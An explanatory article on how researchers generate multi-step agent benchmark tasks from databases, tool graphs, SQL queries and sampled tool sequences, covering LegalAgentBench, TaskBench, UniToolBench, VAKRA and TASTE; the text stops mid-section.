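# Generating Multi-Step Benchmark Tasks for LLM Agents from Databases and Tools

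## What a generated benchmark consists of and how it is built

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a rule for checking the result, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Some benchmarks test agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that work on a task over several turns by calling tools, such as a database lookup or a calculator, and reading the results. For most agent benchmarks, people write the tasks one at a time. For a smaller group, the designers start from a database and a set of tools, work out which tool calls can follow one another, and have a program turn chains of calls into questions whose answers it can compute. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a six-step method of this kind in *LegalAgentBench* and use it to make 300 tasks about Chinese law.

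### Tool calls and multi-step tasks

A tool is a function with a name, inputs and an output. An LLM only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. A surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model then makes another call or gives its answer.

Li and colleagues write this loop as three equations. At step t, the agent is in a state sₜ, which holds the information gathered so far, and it chooses an action aₜ = π(sₜ, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁), where π is the agent's way of deciding and each o is what an earlier call returned. The environment returns oₜ = f(aₜ), which is a result if the call was valid and an error message otherwise. The state then becomes sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), where u adds the latest action and what it returned to the state. The loop ends when the agent finishes or reaches a step limit, which Li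 and colleagues set at ten.

A task is multi-step when a later tool call needs something that an earlier call returned. Suppose a user wants to know which courts are in the same area as the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court. No tool in LegalAgentBench takes a court's name and returns its neighbours. One tool takes a court's name and returns its record, including its location, and another takes a province, city and county and returns every court there. The agent therefore has to look up the court, find that it is in Shijingshan District, and pass that location to the second tool, which returns two courts. Each dependent step is a hop, and the sequence of calls that solves the task is its solution path. Two independent lookups would also take two calls, but the agent could make them in either order.

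### The parts of a task

The task needs four things besides the Beijing question. The first is a starting environment, meaning the data as they stand when the agent begins. The second is a set of tools for reading or changing those data. The third is a reference answer, in this case the names of the two courts, and the fourth is a rule for scoring the agent's output against it. Li and colleagues search the agent's reply for keywords and award the fraction that appear, so an agent that names one of the two courts gets half the credit.

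When the agent's job is to change something, the reference answer can be the state the database should end up in. τ²-Bench is a widely used benchmark of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, in which a second LLM plays the customer. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the designers run a correct sequence of calls and record the resulting database state. The agent passes if its conversation ends with the database in an equivalent state, whatever steps it took. This suits tasks like changing a booking, where several orders of work are equally good.

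Designers usually also keep the solution path, which the agent never sees, to compute the reference answer and measure the task's length. Most of the advantages of generated tasks come from the program starting with this path, whereas an author who begins with a story about a customer has to work it out afterwards.

### Why designers generate tasks

The most obvious reason to generate tasks is that writing them by hand is laborious and expensive. Keren and colleagues point out that for each task in the style of τ²-Bench, an author has to write the instructions, set up the database, derive the correct calls, and verify that the target state is consistent and reachable. Even careful authors make mistakes. A later review of τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, found dozens of invalid tasks. Specialist fields also require paying experts. *AutoSciBench* (2026), which covers computational biology,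 materials science and clinical imaging, cites the expense of expert annotation as one reason scientific benchmarks are hard to update as agents improve.

Benchmarks need updates because they saturate, meaning that strong models solve nearly every task and the scores no longer separate them. In tests by Keren and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the three τ²-Bench domains, but between 0.28 and 0.61 on tasks the researchers generated for the same domains. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 16 benchmarks that an automated system built from existing datasets. Models scored lower on them than on the originals, and the gaps between models were wider.

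Lower scores do not prove that the new tasks are better, because impossible tasks also lower scores. Keren and colleagues also made their simulated customers vaguer and planted decoy records in the database, so their figures combine the effects of new tool sequences and deliberate obstacles. To guard against impossible tasks, they had another agent solve the plain version of each task with partial hints before they made it harder.

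Designers also want to know in advance what kind of task they have and how hard it is. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how uneven τ²-Bench is. Its telecom tasks take 59.6 steps on average, against 24.9 for the airline and 26.6 for the shop. Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic earned about 74–79% of the available reward in the shop and only 34–49% in telecom. An average over the domains therefore depends heavily on how many tasks each one contributes. Yang and colleagues instead built timetable-like puzzles in which the designer sets the number of empty slots the agent must fill and the number of misleading candidates. These puzzles are much less like real work than a customer's complaint is. Generating tasks from chains of tool calls is a compromise, because the data can be real and the designer still fixes the number of steps before any question is written.

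### From question sets to agent tasks

The method is older than LLM agents and comes from research on answering questions over knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Germany, capital, Berlin". Freebase, DBpedia and Wikidata are the best-known examples. People normally have to query these databases in a formal language such as SPARQL. Researchers wanted systems that could translate ordinary questions into such queries, and they needed pairs of questions and queries to train and test them.

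At first people made these pairs by hand. Free917 and the early QALD sets contain hundreds of questions each. WebQuestions, from 2013, was larger because its makers took popular questions from Google search and paid crowd workers to find the answers. A later check found only 66% of those answers completely correct. *On Generating Characteristic-rich Question Sets for QA Evaluation* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2016) cites that figure and adds that search logs contain few hard questions, because people learn what search engines can handle and mostly ask simple things.

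Su and colleagues started with queries and wrote questions from them, as Wang and colleagues had done in 2015 for closed subjects such as basketball. A program generated the queries from Freebase, and people put them into words. The answers came from running the queries, and the designers knew from the start how many relations each question involved and whether it required counting or comparing. With paraphrases from 160 crowd workers, 500 queries produced 5,166 questions.

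LC-QuAD, which Trivedi, Maheshwari, Dubey and colleagues introduced in 2017, turned the reversal into something like a standard series of steps. Maheshwari, Dubey and colleagues illustrate the process in *How to Revert Question Answering on Knowledge Graphs*. The program starts from an intended answer, such as Berlin, and collects the facts within two links of it in DBpedia. It fits some of those facts into a query template to produce a query for the capital of Germany. A matching sentence template produces "What is the capital of Germany?", though the generated questions are often in worse English than this. A native speaker, who need not know SPARQL, corrects and rephrases the question, and an independent reviewer checks the result.

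The first LC-QuAD has 5,000 questions from 38 templates. In *Template-based Question Answering using Recursive Neural Networks*, Athreya, Bansal and colleagues (2020) found that 14 templates supply over 80% of the questions and three supply only one each. For the second version, described in *LC-QuAD 2.0*, Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues moved the wording to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In three separate jobs, workers turned the template sentence into a proper question, paraphrased it, and judged whether the meaning had been preserved. This produced 30,000 questions from 22 templates.

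These sets tested systems that translate a question into a query. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reuses some of their questions but has the model answer by calling tools instead of writing a query. One of its eight environments is Freebase, which has more than 45 million entities (the people, places and things that it records) and 3 billion facts. The model gets seven tools, which list the relations attached to an entity, follow one relation, intersect two sets of results, list numerical attributes, pick the largest or smallest item, and count. The questions are the 1,663 from three earlier sets, including the one by Su and colleagues, that need at least five tool calls. The correct sequence of calls for each question comes from the existing annotations.

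The worked example is a question about who designed a rocket engine that burns kerosene and runs on a "gas-generator cycle". The agent needs seven calls to answer it. It lists the relations of "gas-generator cycle", follows the one that leads to engines, does the same for "kerosene", intersects the two sets of engines, lists the relations of the result, and follows the one for designers. The graph is too large to fit into a prompt, so the agent has to discover which relations exist as it goes. This exploration turns an old question into an agent task. By reusing older question sets, AgentBench also took over any errors they contained, and a 2025 audit by Zhang and colleagues found many in two of the three.

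### LegalAgentBench in six steps

Li and colleagues generated new questions for their own database and tools instead of borrowing existing questions. Their environment consists of 17 collections of public legal and business data. Fourteen are tables that cover, among other things, 3,413 courts, 4,768 law firms, 10,125 company registrations and 24,372 court cases involving listed companies. Some tables are small, such as the 13-row table of debtors whom courts have listed as dishonest. The other three collections are for text search and contain 26,951 entries from law books, 55,347 articles of law and 2,370 official guiding cases.

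The agent reaches these data through 37 tools. Twenty-eight of them look things up in the tables, and each accepts particular kinds of input. For example, the table of court cases has one tool that takes a case number, one that takes a company and one that takes a law firm. The inputs that each lookup accepts determine which call can follow which. Three other tools search the document collections, five do arithmetic or sorting, and one ends the task.

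One published task shows how the six steps fit together. A user gives a company's 18-character registration code and asks for the total amount at stake in the court cases that restrict the company's spending.

1. The designers draw a planning tree. Its root is an unknown entity, its branches are the tools that accept that entity, and its nodes are the information that comes back. A registration code leads to a company name, the name leads to a list of cases, and the amounts in the list can go to the adding tool.
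2. They select paths through the tree, layer by layer, so that the tasks range from one hop to five and the paths overlap as little as possible.
3. They look for entities that complete the path. Most companies fail here, since the table of spending restrictions has only 46 rows. Li and colleagues try every possible entity and keep two that work for each path.
4. A program produces a clumsy question of the form "What is the X of the Y of Z?", which gives the path away, and GPT-4 rewrites it in more natural language.
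5. The program runs the calls and stores the result. The company in the example has four cases, which add up to 3,546,224 yuan.
6. People check every question, path and answer, and correct them where necessary.

The answer in the fifth step depends on the path and the entity, not on the wording of the question. If GPT-4 changes the meaning of a question when rewording it, the stored answer will be wrong for the new version, so the reviewers have to confirm that both versions lead to the same answer.

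The finished set has 80 one-hop tasks, 80 two-hop, 60 three-hop, 40 four-hop and 20 five-hop. It also has 20 writing tasks, in which the agent drafts a defence statement for a lawsuit. The agent looks up the company and its law firm and searches for relevant law, and most of these calls do not depend on one another.

### Two meanings of "scalable"

Li and colleagues call their process scalable. One meaning of this is that the same data will yield more tasks. Once a path or query exists, a program can put other entities into it with almost no extra work. *Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) did this for GrailQA, a set of Freebase questions, and got 64,331 questions from 4,969 distinct queries. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of variety. SimpleQuestions has 108,442 questions from only 2,004 query forms, and more than 3,000 of the questions are about where somebody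 was born. LegalAgentBench is also limited by its data, because a path through a table of 13 rows cannot supply many different tasks.

"Scalable" can also mean that the method works on new data. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) offer evidence of scalability in both senses in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*. Their system, in which an LLM writes the questions and the queries, produced 32,099 questions from Wikidata. In a separate small trial, it also generated valid questions from Hetionet, a biomedical graph with quite different entities and relations.

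Li and colleagues offer less evidence that their process extends to new knowledge bases and tools. They state that it does, and they plan versions for other languages and legal systems, but the benchmark they built covers only Chinese law. One set of query tools can serve many knowledge graphs because the graphs all have the same subject-relation-object form, whatever they describe, but the 28 lookup tools in LegalAgentBench fit particular tables of Chinese courts, companies and law firms. A designer who wanted the same kind of benchmark for hospital records would have to write new tools before building any trees.

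## From tools to a planning tree or tool graph

To pick chains of tool calls, a program needs a record of which calls can follow which. LegalAgentBench stores this record as a planning tree, and several other benchmarks store it as a tool graph. Both come from comparing what one tool returns with what another accepts.

### Matching outputs to inputs

Each tool t has a set In(t) of the kinds of value it needs and a set Out(t) of the kinds of value it returns. Tool a links to tool b when Out(a) and In(b) share at least one kind, so b can use something that a returns. Any other inputs b needs must come from the question or from other calls. The kinds must be finer than programming-language data types. A court's name and a company's name are both strings, but a court lookup can use only the court's name.

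*Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents*, a 2025 survey, gives a general definition of a tool graph in which each tool is a node and each link is an arrow between two nodes. Li and colleagues instead use a planning tree with information at the nodes and tools as the branches. The root is an unknown entity, and new branches grow from the result of each tool call. Every path down from the root is therefore a possible solution path, and the question will ask for the information at its end.

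A tool graph contains each tool once, whereas a tree repeats a tool wherever an agent could call it. The tree is therefore larger, but it shows what an agent can reach from one kind of starting point and which piece of information links each call to the next. An arrow in a plain tool graph shows only that some output of one tool fits some input of another. ControlLLM, a system the survey describes, keeps the linking information in a graph by making both tools and resources nodes.

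### A tree built by hand

LegalAgentBench lists each tool's input and output, which is enough to draw part of the tree behind the spending-restriction question. The root is a company's registration code.

```
registration code
└─ find company by code → company name
   ├─ list spending restrictions → list of cases
   │  ├─ (amounts) add up → total
   │  ├─ (court) look up court → court record
   │  └─ (legal representative) no tool accepts this
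   ├─ look up parent company → parent and its investment
   └─ seven other tools
```

Only one of the 37 tools accepts a registration code, so the root has a single branch, which leads to the company's name. Nine tools accept a company name. Together they return the company's stock-market profile, registration record, parent, subsidiaries, lawsuits, and four kinds of enforcement or penalty case.

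One of the nine tools returns the list of cases that restrict the company's spending. Each case has eight fields, which determine which tools can come next. The amounts are numbers, so they can go to the adding tool. The name of the court that enforces the restriction can go to any of six tools. The legal representative field can only end a path, because no tool accepts a person's name.

The path through the amounts produces the question about the total at stake, which takes three calls to answer. A path that stops at the list produces a two-call question, such as which cases restrict the company. A path through the court could produce a question about the court's address. A designer can derive all three questions from the same tree before looking at any particular company.

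The defence-statement tasks, by contrast, already name the client company and its law firm, so neither lookup depends on the other. The agent combines the results only in the finished document.

A tree cannot show this meeting point, because each of its nodes has one parent. The usual remedy is a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows in which branches can join and no path returns to its start. Question-answering tasks need joins too. To find the difference between two companies' penalties, an agent has to follow one chain of calls for each company and pass both totals to the subtraction tool. Li and colleagues use parallel calls in their writing tasks, but their other solution paths are serial.

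The published steps for the defence-statement example also mistakenly use the court lookup to find the law firm's head and telephone number. That tool takes a court's name, and LegalAgentBench has a separate lookup for law firms. The two are easy to confuse because both return a head and a telephone number. A program that compared each call with the tool's declared input would have caught the mistake.

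### Graphs that people define

Drawing the tree by hand works for 37 tools that were designed together. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song et al., 2024) builds tool graphs for three looser collections. One has 23 kinds of AI model, such as translators and image captioners, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Another has 40 multimedia tools, such as video editors and file downloaders. Both graphs link two tools if the output type of one matches the input type of the other, using broad types such as text, image, audio and video.

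Broad types produce dense graphs. The Hugging Face graph has 225 of the 506 possible links between its 23 tools (44%), and the multimedia graph has 449 of 1,560 (29%).

The third collection has 40 everyday services, such as booking a flight or sending a text message. Here a link means that one call can come after another in time, even if it uses nothing from the earlier call. The graph has 1,560 links (40 × 39), so every service links to every other and the graph rules out no sequence. Shen and colleagues wrote only the documentation for these services, not working versions, so no program can run a path through them to get an answer.

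To make a task, a program samples a small piece of the graph, and GPT-4 writes a user request that needs those tools, along with the steps and the input for each call. Shen and colleagues tested whether the links between tools helped by also giving GPT-4 the same tools without the links. Three experts rated samples from each method on a scale of 1 to 5. With the links, the average score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 for naturalness and from 3.27 to 4.01 for complexity. The score for how well the tool calls matched the request barely changed, from 3.62 to 3.66. Links seem to make the requests more coherent, though the samples were small and the raters few.

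People had to collect the tools, set the linking rules and check the output. They kept only 60–63% of the generated tasks in each collection. The reviewers still found faults in about 12% of a sample of 148 tasks, most often wrong dependencies between tools.

### Links that a model predicts

Reviewing every possible link by hand becomes impractical as the collection grows, because N tools have N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolBench*, give the job to an LLM. For each ordered pair, the model reads both tools' descriptions, inputs and outputs and judges whether the first should lead to the second. The researchers do not take its one-word answer. They read the raw scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no", here written y and n, and convert them into a probability:

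P(link) = exp(y/T) / (exp(y/T) + exp(n/T))

T is a constant that makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme so that they better match how often the links exist. The program adds a link when P reaches a chosen threshold.

Guo and colleagues compared the predicted links with TaskBench's three graphs. Precision is the share of predicted links that appear in the human graph, and recall is the share of links in the human graph that the model predicted.

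| Collection | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.81 | 0.75 | 63 minutes |
| Multimedia | 0.85 | 0.77 | 210 minutes |
| Everyday services | 0.99 | 0.98 | 216 minutes |

The near-perfect result for the everyday services is uninformative because every possible pair in that graph is a link, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 1.00 on both measures. Only the other two rows test how well links are predicted, and in the Hugging Face graph about one predicted link in five is false. If these errors were independent, a three-link path would have a 53% chance of containing no false links.

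Guo and colleagues reduce this risk with a beam search. The search starts from each tool in turn and extends the path along every available link. After each extension, it keeps a fixed number of paths with the highest sums of link probabilities, and it continues to a maximum depth.

Adding the probabilities is an odd choice, since one false link spoils a task. A path with links of 0.98 and 0.52 scores 1.50 and beats a path with two links of 0.74, which scores 1.48. But if links fail independently, the chance that both are sound is 51% for the first path and 55% for the second. Multiplying the probabilities would correctly rank the second path higher. Guo and colleagues report no precision figure for the paths that the search selects, so it is unclear how many false links the search removes.

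The final benchmark combines 197 tools from several collections, and the model found 13,137 links between them. The precision of these links is unknown because there is no human-made graph of this larger set to check them against. The sampled paths covered 92% of the tool types but fewer than half of the link types. Three experts rated the resulting tasks high on clarity but only 2.12 out of 5 on complexity, which an LLM judge rated 3.97.

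One published example suggests why. The user wants a pizza delivered to an address, then a taxi to the same address, and then a text message confirming both orders. The task takes three tools, but the request contains everything each call needs, so no step depends on another.

This mainly reduces human labour, since nobody has to judge the links one by one. Computing time still grows with the square of the number of tools. At about eight seconds per pair, based on the timings above, checking all 38,612 pairs among 197 tools would take about three and a half days. *Tool Graph Retriever* (2025) describes the same problem in a system that uses predicted dependencies to help agents find relevant tools. The paper proposes simple rules to discard obviously unrelated pairs before a model processes them. It also reports training a classifier to detect dependencies, whose accuracy suffered from a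 shortage of labelled examples.

Another limit of UniToolBench, shared with TaskBench, is that it never runs the tools. It scores a model by comparing the model's planned calls with the reference calls. An LLM generates the inputs in the reference calls, and a wrong input can go unnoticed because the calls are never run.

### Chains taken from database queries

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi et al., 2025) starts from plans that already work, so it does not need to predict links. The plans come from BIRD-SQL, a collection of questions that people wrote about real databases, each with a correct query in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. A SQL query already specifies a series of operations, such as selecting rows, sorting or grouping them, and returning particular values. A parser splits the query into these operations, and a program maps each one to a tool call. *Live API-Bench*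 keeps the task only if the calls return the same result as the original query.

They package the same data in three ways:

- **SLOT** has seven general tools, such as one for filtering and one for sorting. The agent has to specify the column, the condition and the value each time.
- **SEL** splits these into many narrower tools. "Filter where equal to" and "filter where greater than" become separate tools, and each column gets its own retrieval tool.
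- **REST** has a specific tool for nearly every question, so one call is enough. An LLM writes the code for these tools, and a checking step discards any whose output differs from the SQL result.

Together these make 2,513 working tools over 11 databases. They test different abilities, so the scores differ. The table gives the best completion rates that Elder and colleagues obtained, first with models that had to produce all their calls at once and then with ReAct agents, which make one call at a time and read the result before making the next. The last column comes from *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), in which an overlapping IBM team extended the method to over 8,000 tools in 62 subject areas. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model they tested.

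| Version | Tools offered per question | Average calls | Best model, all calls at once | Best ReAct agent | GPT-5.5 in VAKRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 7 | 2.7 | 7% | 15% | 50% |
| SEL | 49 | 2.9 | 16% | 17% | 51% |
| REST | 125 | 1 | 47% | 50% | 70% |

The two middle columns of results cover models from 2024, so they don't reflect what current models can do. GPT-5.5's higher scores are not a clean measure of progress either, because Naik and colleagues used different questions and accepted alternative sequences of calls that retrieve the right information.

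The breakdown of GPT-5.5's errors is more useful for a designer choosing how to package tools. On SLOT, it chose the right tools in 87% of tasks, but only 64% also had the right input values. On SEL, it chose the right tools in 61% of tasks, and nearly all of those also had the right values. Splitting a general tool into many specific ones moves the difficulty from filling in the inputs to finding the tool.

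Clear names matter a lot for the general tools. When Elder and colleagues replaced all tool and input names with meaningless ones, the agents' completion rates fell almost to zero on SLOT and SEL, but by only about 3% on REST, where every tool has a detailed description.

This approach needs people to write good questions and correct queries, but BIRD-SQL already provided both. The queries only read data, and Elder and colleagues leave out nested queries, conditional expressions and complicated combinations of filters, for which the right sequence of calls is ambiguous.

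Another restriction in SLOT and SEL matters more for multi-step tasks. When a query needs several tables, the program merges them into one before the agent begins, so their chains consist of operations on a single table. The agent doesn't have to look up a record in one table and use a value from it to search another, as it would in a LegalAgentBench hop.

VAKRA restores such hops by matching the named entities in the BIRD-SQL questions to Wikidata entries and linking two REST-style tools when the output of one supplies an input of the other. Naik and colleagues follow these links from tool to tool and have an LLM merge the separate questions into one. Links based on particular entities are more reliable than links based on broad types, but there are fewer of them. The test set has 869 multi-step tasks, against 1,597 that need a single REST-style call. People reviewed a sample of 60 questions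 from each of the two multi-step settings, but they did not review the links themselves.

### Where the links break down

Values of the same kind can differ in meaning, even when the kinds are chosen carefully. Six LegalAgentBench tools accept a case number, but each searches a different table. The number of a spending-restriction case is a valid input to all six, but the tree doesn't guarantee that the other five tables contain it. The tool list also gives "court name" as the input for one search of administrative penalties, while the tool's description specifies the penalising authority, which may be a government agency. The "plaintiff" field in the lawsuit table can hold a person's name as well as a company's, so a link from it to a company lookup works for only some lawsuits.

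TaskBench's broader types allow stranger combinations. In one faulty task, a user wants articles about climate change, an analysis of their sentiment, and a translation of any that are not in English. The reference solution passes the sentiment tool's output to the translator, so the translator receives a label such as "negative" instead of an article. The type check accepts this link because both tools handle text.

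Such a false link produces a task that makes no sense or has no solution, and someone may notice. A missing link is harder to detect because the designers never generate the tasks that would have used it. It can also hide a shortcut from them, since an agent may find a direct route between two tools they did not know were connected. Guo and colleagues' model missed about a quarter of the human links in the Hugging Face and multimedia graphs.

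Many tools return several records, which causes trouble when the next tool accepts only one value. The list of spending restrictions works well with the adding tool, which takes all the amounts together. If the next step were to look up the court in each case, a company with four cases might need four calls, but the tree would still show one branch. The question then has to ask about all the cases or specify one, such as the most recent, so that the task has only one correct answer.

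Many links also run in both directions. A text-to-image tool and an image captioner can each take the other's output as input, and a company leads to its parent, whose list of subsidiaries leads back to the company. A tree that followed these links would never end. Shen and colleagues prevent loops by allowing each tool only once per task, but this would also forbid many sensible tasks, such as the SLOT questions that need two filters. A more precise rule would forbid a path from returning to an entity it has already visited.

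The question in LegalAgentBench about courts near the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court shows what can happen without it. The district search also returns the court named in the question, which is one of the two names in the reference answer. An agent that repeated that name without calling any tools would get half the credit.

Free-text search fits the scheme worst. A search tool accepts any text, so every tool that returns text can lead to it, and the passages it returns may not contain the name or number that the next call needs. In the defence-statement task, the passages go straight into the finished document, so no later call depends on them. Naik and colleagues do use search results as input for later calls. They use the Wikidata entries to connect passages to tools, and an LLM removes documents that could answer a question meant for the database.

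The agents then have to extract the right value from prose. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found it in 33% of 58 such questions. When the value came from another database tool, the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 60% of 790 questions.

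## Choosing which paths become tasks

Even a small planning tree holds more paths than a benchmark can use. LegalAgentBench's tree starting from a registration code has nine branches at the second call, and one of them leads to at least seven more. Designers therefore must sample. Sampling paths at random from the whole tree would produce mostly long ones, because each layer tends to hold more paths than the layer above it. Many of the sampled paths would also share the same few calls near the root.

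### Layer by layer

Li and colleagues measure difficulty by the depth of a path and variety by the breadth of the tree. They select paths layer by layer so that they can set the number of tasks at each depth, and they keep the overlap between depths low to spread the tasks over more branches.

The number of tasks falls from 80 for one hop to 20 for five, although the shallow layers contain the fewest possible paths. The writing tasks, which use parallel calls, are not part of this scheme.

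The tasks are less varied than their number suggests. With two entities for each path, the 280 serial tasks would come from about 140 paths, only ten of which have five hops. An agent that cannot complete the tasks from one of those ten paths loses a tenth of its five-hop score.

The number of different tool sequences is probably even smaller. With two entities per path, there would be 40 one-hop paths, but LegalAgentBench has only 36 tools besides the one that ends a task. Unless some paths supplied more than two tasks, several one-hop paths must use the same tool and differ only in the field the question asks for, such as a court's address or telephone number.

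Low overlap between depths stops a single weakness from counting several times. If every three-hop path extended a two-hop path already in the benchmark, an agent that misused one early tool would fail at both depths. But low overlap also means that tasks of different depths use different tools, so a lower score on the longer tasks may come from the tools rather than the extra step. Some overlap is unavoidable, since every path from a registration code begins with the same call.

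### A worked example of coverage

Li and colleagues say they follow a "maximum coverage strategy" but do not give an algorithm. The maximum coverage problem is to pick a fixed number of sets that together contain as many different items as possible. Here the sets are paths, and the items are the links between consecutive tools. Finding the best selection takes too long for large collections, so programs usually use a greedy method, which repeatedly takes the path that adds the most new links. This method always reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible coverage.

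The table below illustrates this with LegalAgentBench's tools and is not a reconstruction of what Li and colleagues did. Each of the six candidate paths has a first call that finds a company's name from its registration code, then three more calls, which makes three links. The numbers show how many new links each path would add in each round. Bold marks the program's choice, and ties go to the path higher in the list.

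| Calls after finding the company's name | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spending restrictions → court record → courts in the same area | **3** | | | |
| 2. Lawsuits → law firm record → law firms in the same area | 3 | **3** | | |
| 3. Parent company → its spending restrictions → court record | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4. Parent company → its lawsuits → law firm record | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
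| 5. Parent company → its spending restrictions → add up the amounts | 3 | 3 | **3** | |
| 6. Lawsuits → all lawsuits of one law firm → add up the amounts | 3 | 3 | 2 | **2** |

The four chosen paths cover 11 of the 12 links. The first four paths on the list would have covered only nine.

Which tasks look redundant depends on whether the program counts pairs of tools or longer runs. Path 3 adds nothing in the last round because each of its links already appears in some other path. If the program counted runs of three tools, path 3 would still add something new, because no chosen task goes from a parent company through its spending restrictions to a court.

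### Random walks on a tool graph

A program can also sample paths by walking through a tool graph, without building a tree. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* to make training tasks for their AgentScaler models. They collected more than 30,000 tools and linked pairs whose parameters had similar enough numerical representations. A clustering algorithm then split the graph into over 1,000 subject areas, and an LLM checked the links within each area.

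To make a task, the program starts at a random tool and follows links until it reaches a step limit or a tool with no outgoing link. It generates the inputs for each call and runs the call on a database, which produces a correct sequence of calls and a correct final database state.

*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, adds weights to the links. An LLM gives a link a weight of 3 if the second tool strictly needs the first tool's output, 2 if it could use that output but could also get the value elsewhere, and 1 if the two tools are unrelated. With the weight-1 links included, every tool is linked to every other, so a walk can always continue. The walk prefers links with higher weights. An LLM then removes redundant calls and checks that the chain makes sense.

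Such a walk can still go to unrelated tools most of the time. The environments average about ten tools each. Suppose that, of the nine tools a walk could go to next, one requires the current output, one could use it, and seven are unrelated. If the chance of each step is proportional to its weight, the walk follows the strict dependency 25% of the time and goes to an unrelated tool 58% of the time.

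The researchers make tasks harder by allowing longer walks and raising the chance of weak and unrelated links. They want the agent to work out the order of calls without outputs that obviously lead from one call to the next. But an unrelated call lengthens the task without adding a hop.

Random walks also visit some tools far more than others, because a tool with many incoming links is easy to reach. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that walks drift towards a few dominant, simple tools. It also reports that choosing tools at random without a graph is worse and typically produces trivial tasks. Some later systems centre their walks on tools that change the database, so that each task has a consequence.

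Other recent systems differ mainly in when they check that each call can get its inputs:

- **After the walk.** *ASTRA* (2026) samples walks up to a maximum length and discards any chain in which a call lacks a required input or the task makes no sense.
- **At each step.** *EnvFactory* (2026) adds a tool only if the user could supply each required input or an earlier call has produced it.
- **At each step, with real data.** *ToolSpace* (2026) keeps track of the database as the walk proceeds and considers only tools whose inputs it can fill at that moment. If the walk gets stuck, the program backs up and tries again. One published walk has 28 calls across six environments and needed two such retreats.
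- **Backwards.** *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark for business software, picks a tool at random and traces its mandatory inputs back to a tool that needs nothing from any other. Every call in such a chain is there because a later call needs it.

*StateForge* (2026) finds long chains with a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can before trying another, and uses random walks to add chains with different shapes. It then drops chains that share too many tools or links with others. The accepted chains average 69 calls.

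Most of these systems produce training data, where a few strange tasks among thousands do little harm. A benchmark may have only 50 tasks, so its designers need more control over each one.

### TASTE's sampler

Keren and colleagues built the benchmark τᶜ-Bench with their method, TASTE, which does not need a tool graph. An LLM judges whether whole sequences of tool names make sense, and a simple statistical model learns from those judgements which sequences to propose. At this stage the sequences contain no customers, bookings or inputs.

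The statistical model is an n-gram model, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the few items before it. Keren and colleagues use runs of three, so the choice of each tool depends on the two tools before it. The model keeps two tables of counts. C⁺ records how often each tool followed a given pair in plausible sequences, and C⁻ does the same for implausible ones. For a tool t after a pair of tools c, the program turns the counts into two scores:

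S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + λ₀) / (C⁺(c) + N λ₀)

S⁻(t | c) = (C⁻(c, t) + λ₀) / (C⁻(c) + N λ₀)

C⁺(c) and C⁻(c) are the total counts for the pair, N is the number of tools, and λ₀ is 0.1. This small constant gives a combination that the model has never seen a low score instead of zero. The probability of choosing t is then proportional to

(S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ)^T

where λ sets the influence of the implausible examples (Keren and colleagues use 1) and T changes during training.

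As an example with invented counts, suppose an airline agent has 14 tools and has just looked up a booking and cancelled it. The model's data contain this pair of calls ten times in plausible sequences, and in six of them the next call sent the customer a compensation certificate. The pair also appears eight times in implausible sequences, and in seven of them the next call changed the flights on the booking. With T at 1, the certificate gets a value of about 50, a tool that has never followed this pair gets 0.8, and changing the cancelled booking gets 0.01. The model therefore strongly favours the certificate, leaves some chance for tools that have never followed the pair, and nearly rules out the flight change.

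Keren and colleagues call T a temperature, but because it is an exponent in their formula, raising it makes choices less random, the opposite of its effect in most language models. T falls from 3 towards 1 over the training run, so the sampler explores little at first and more as it learns. In the example, the certificate is about 227,000 times as likely as an untried tool when T is 3 and 61 times as likely when T is 1.

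Training begins with the tool sequences of the original τ²-Bench tasks and then repeats the following steps for 3,000 attempts:

1. The program draws a length of up to 15 calls and builds a sequence one tool at a time.
2. Gemini 3 Flash reads the sequence, the company's policy and the tool descriptions, and decides whether a realistic request could lead to these calls in this order. If it rejects the sequence, it marks the calls at fault.
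3. If the sequence is plausible, the program adds all of its three-tool runs to C⁺. If not, it adds only the runs that end in a marked call to C⁻, so the sound parts of a bad sequence do not count against it.

The judge's instructions list typical faults, such as changing a booking the agent never looked up or making any call after a transfer to a human. They also tell the judge to lean towards accepting unusual sequences.

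In the airline domain, the judge accepted 6.7% of sequences made by picking tools at random, 16.7% of those from a model that had seen only the original tasks, and 86.7% of those from the fully trained model. The version that learned from negative examples was 10 points ahead of the version that did not after 400 attempts, and 20 points ahead after 800.

Keren and colleagues call this figure a validity rate, but it measures agreement with the same kind of judge that trained the sampler. It does not show that 86.7% of the sequences would make solvable tasks. They check solvability with the verifier agent that attempts each finished task. All three percentages are consistent with samples of only 30 sequences. If the samples were that small, the true rate for the trained model could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

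### From 2,000 sequences to 50 tasks

The trained model produces 2,000 different sequences for each domain, but the benchmark needs only 50 for the airline and 114 each for the shop and the telecom company, so Keren and colleagues group similar sequences and take one from each group.

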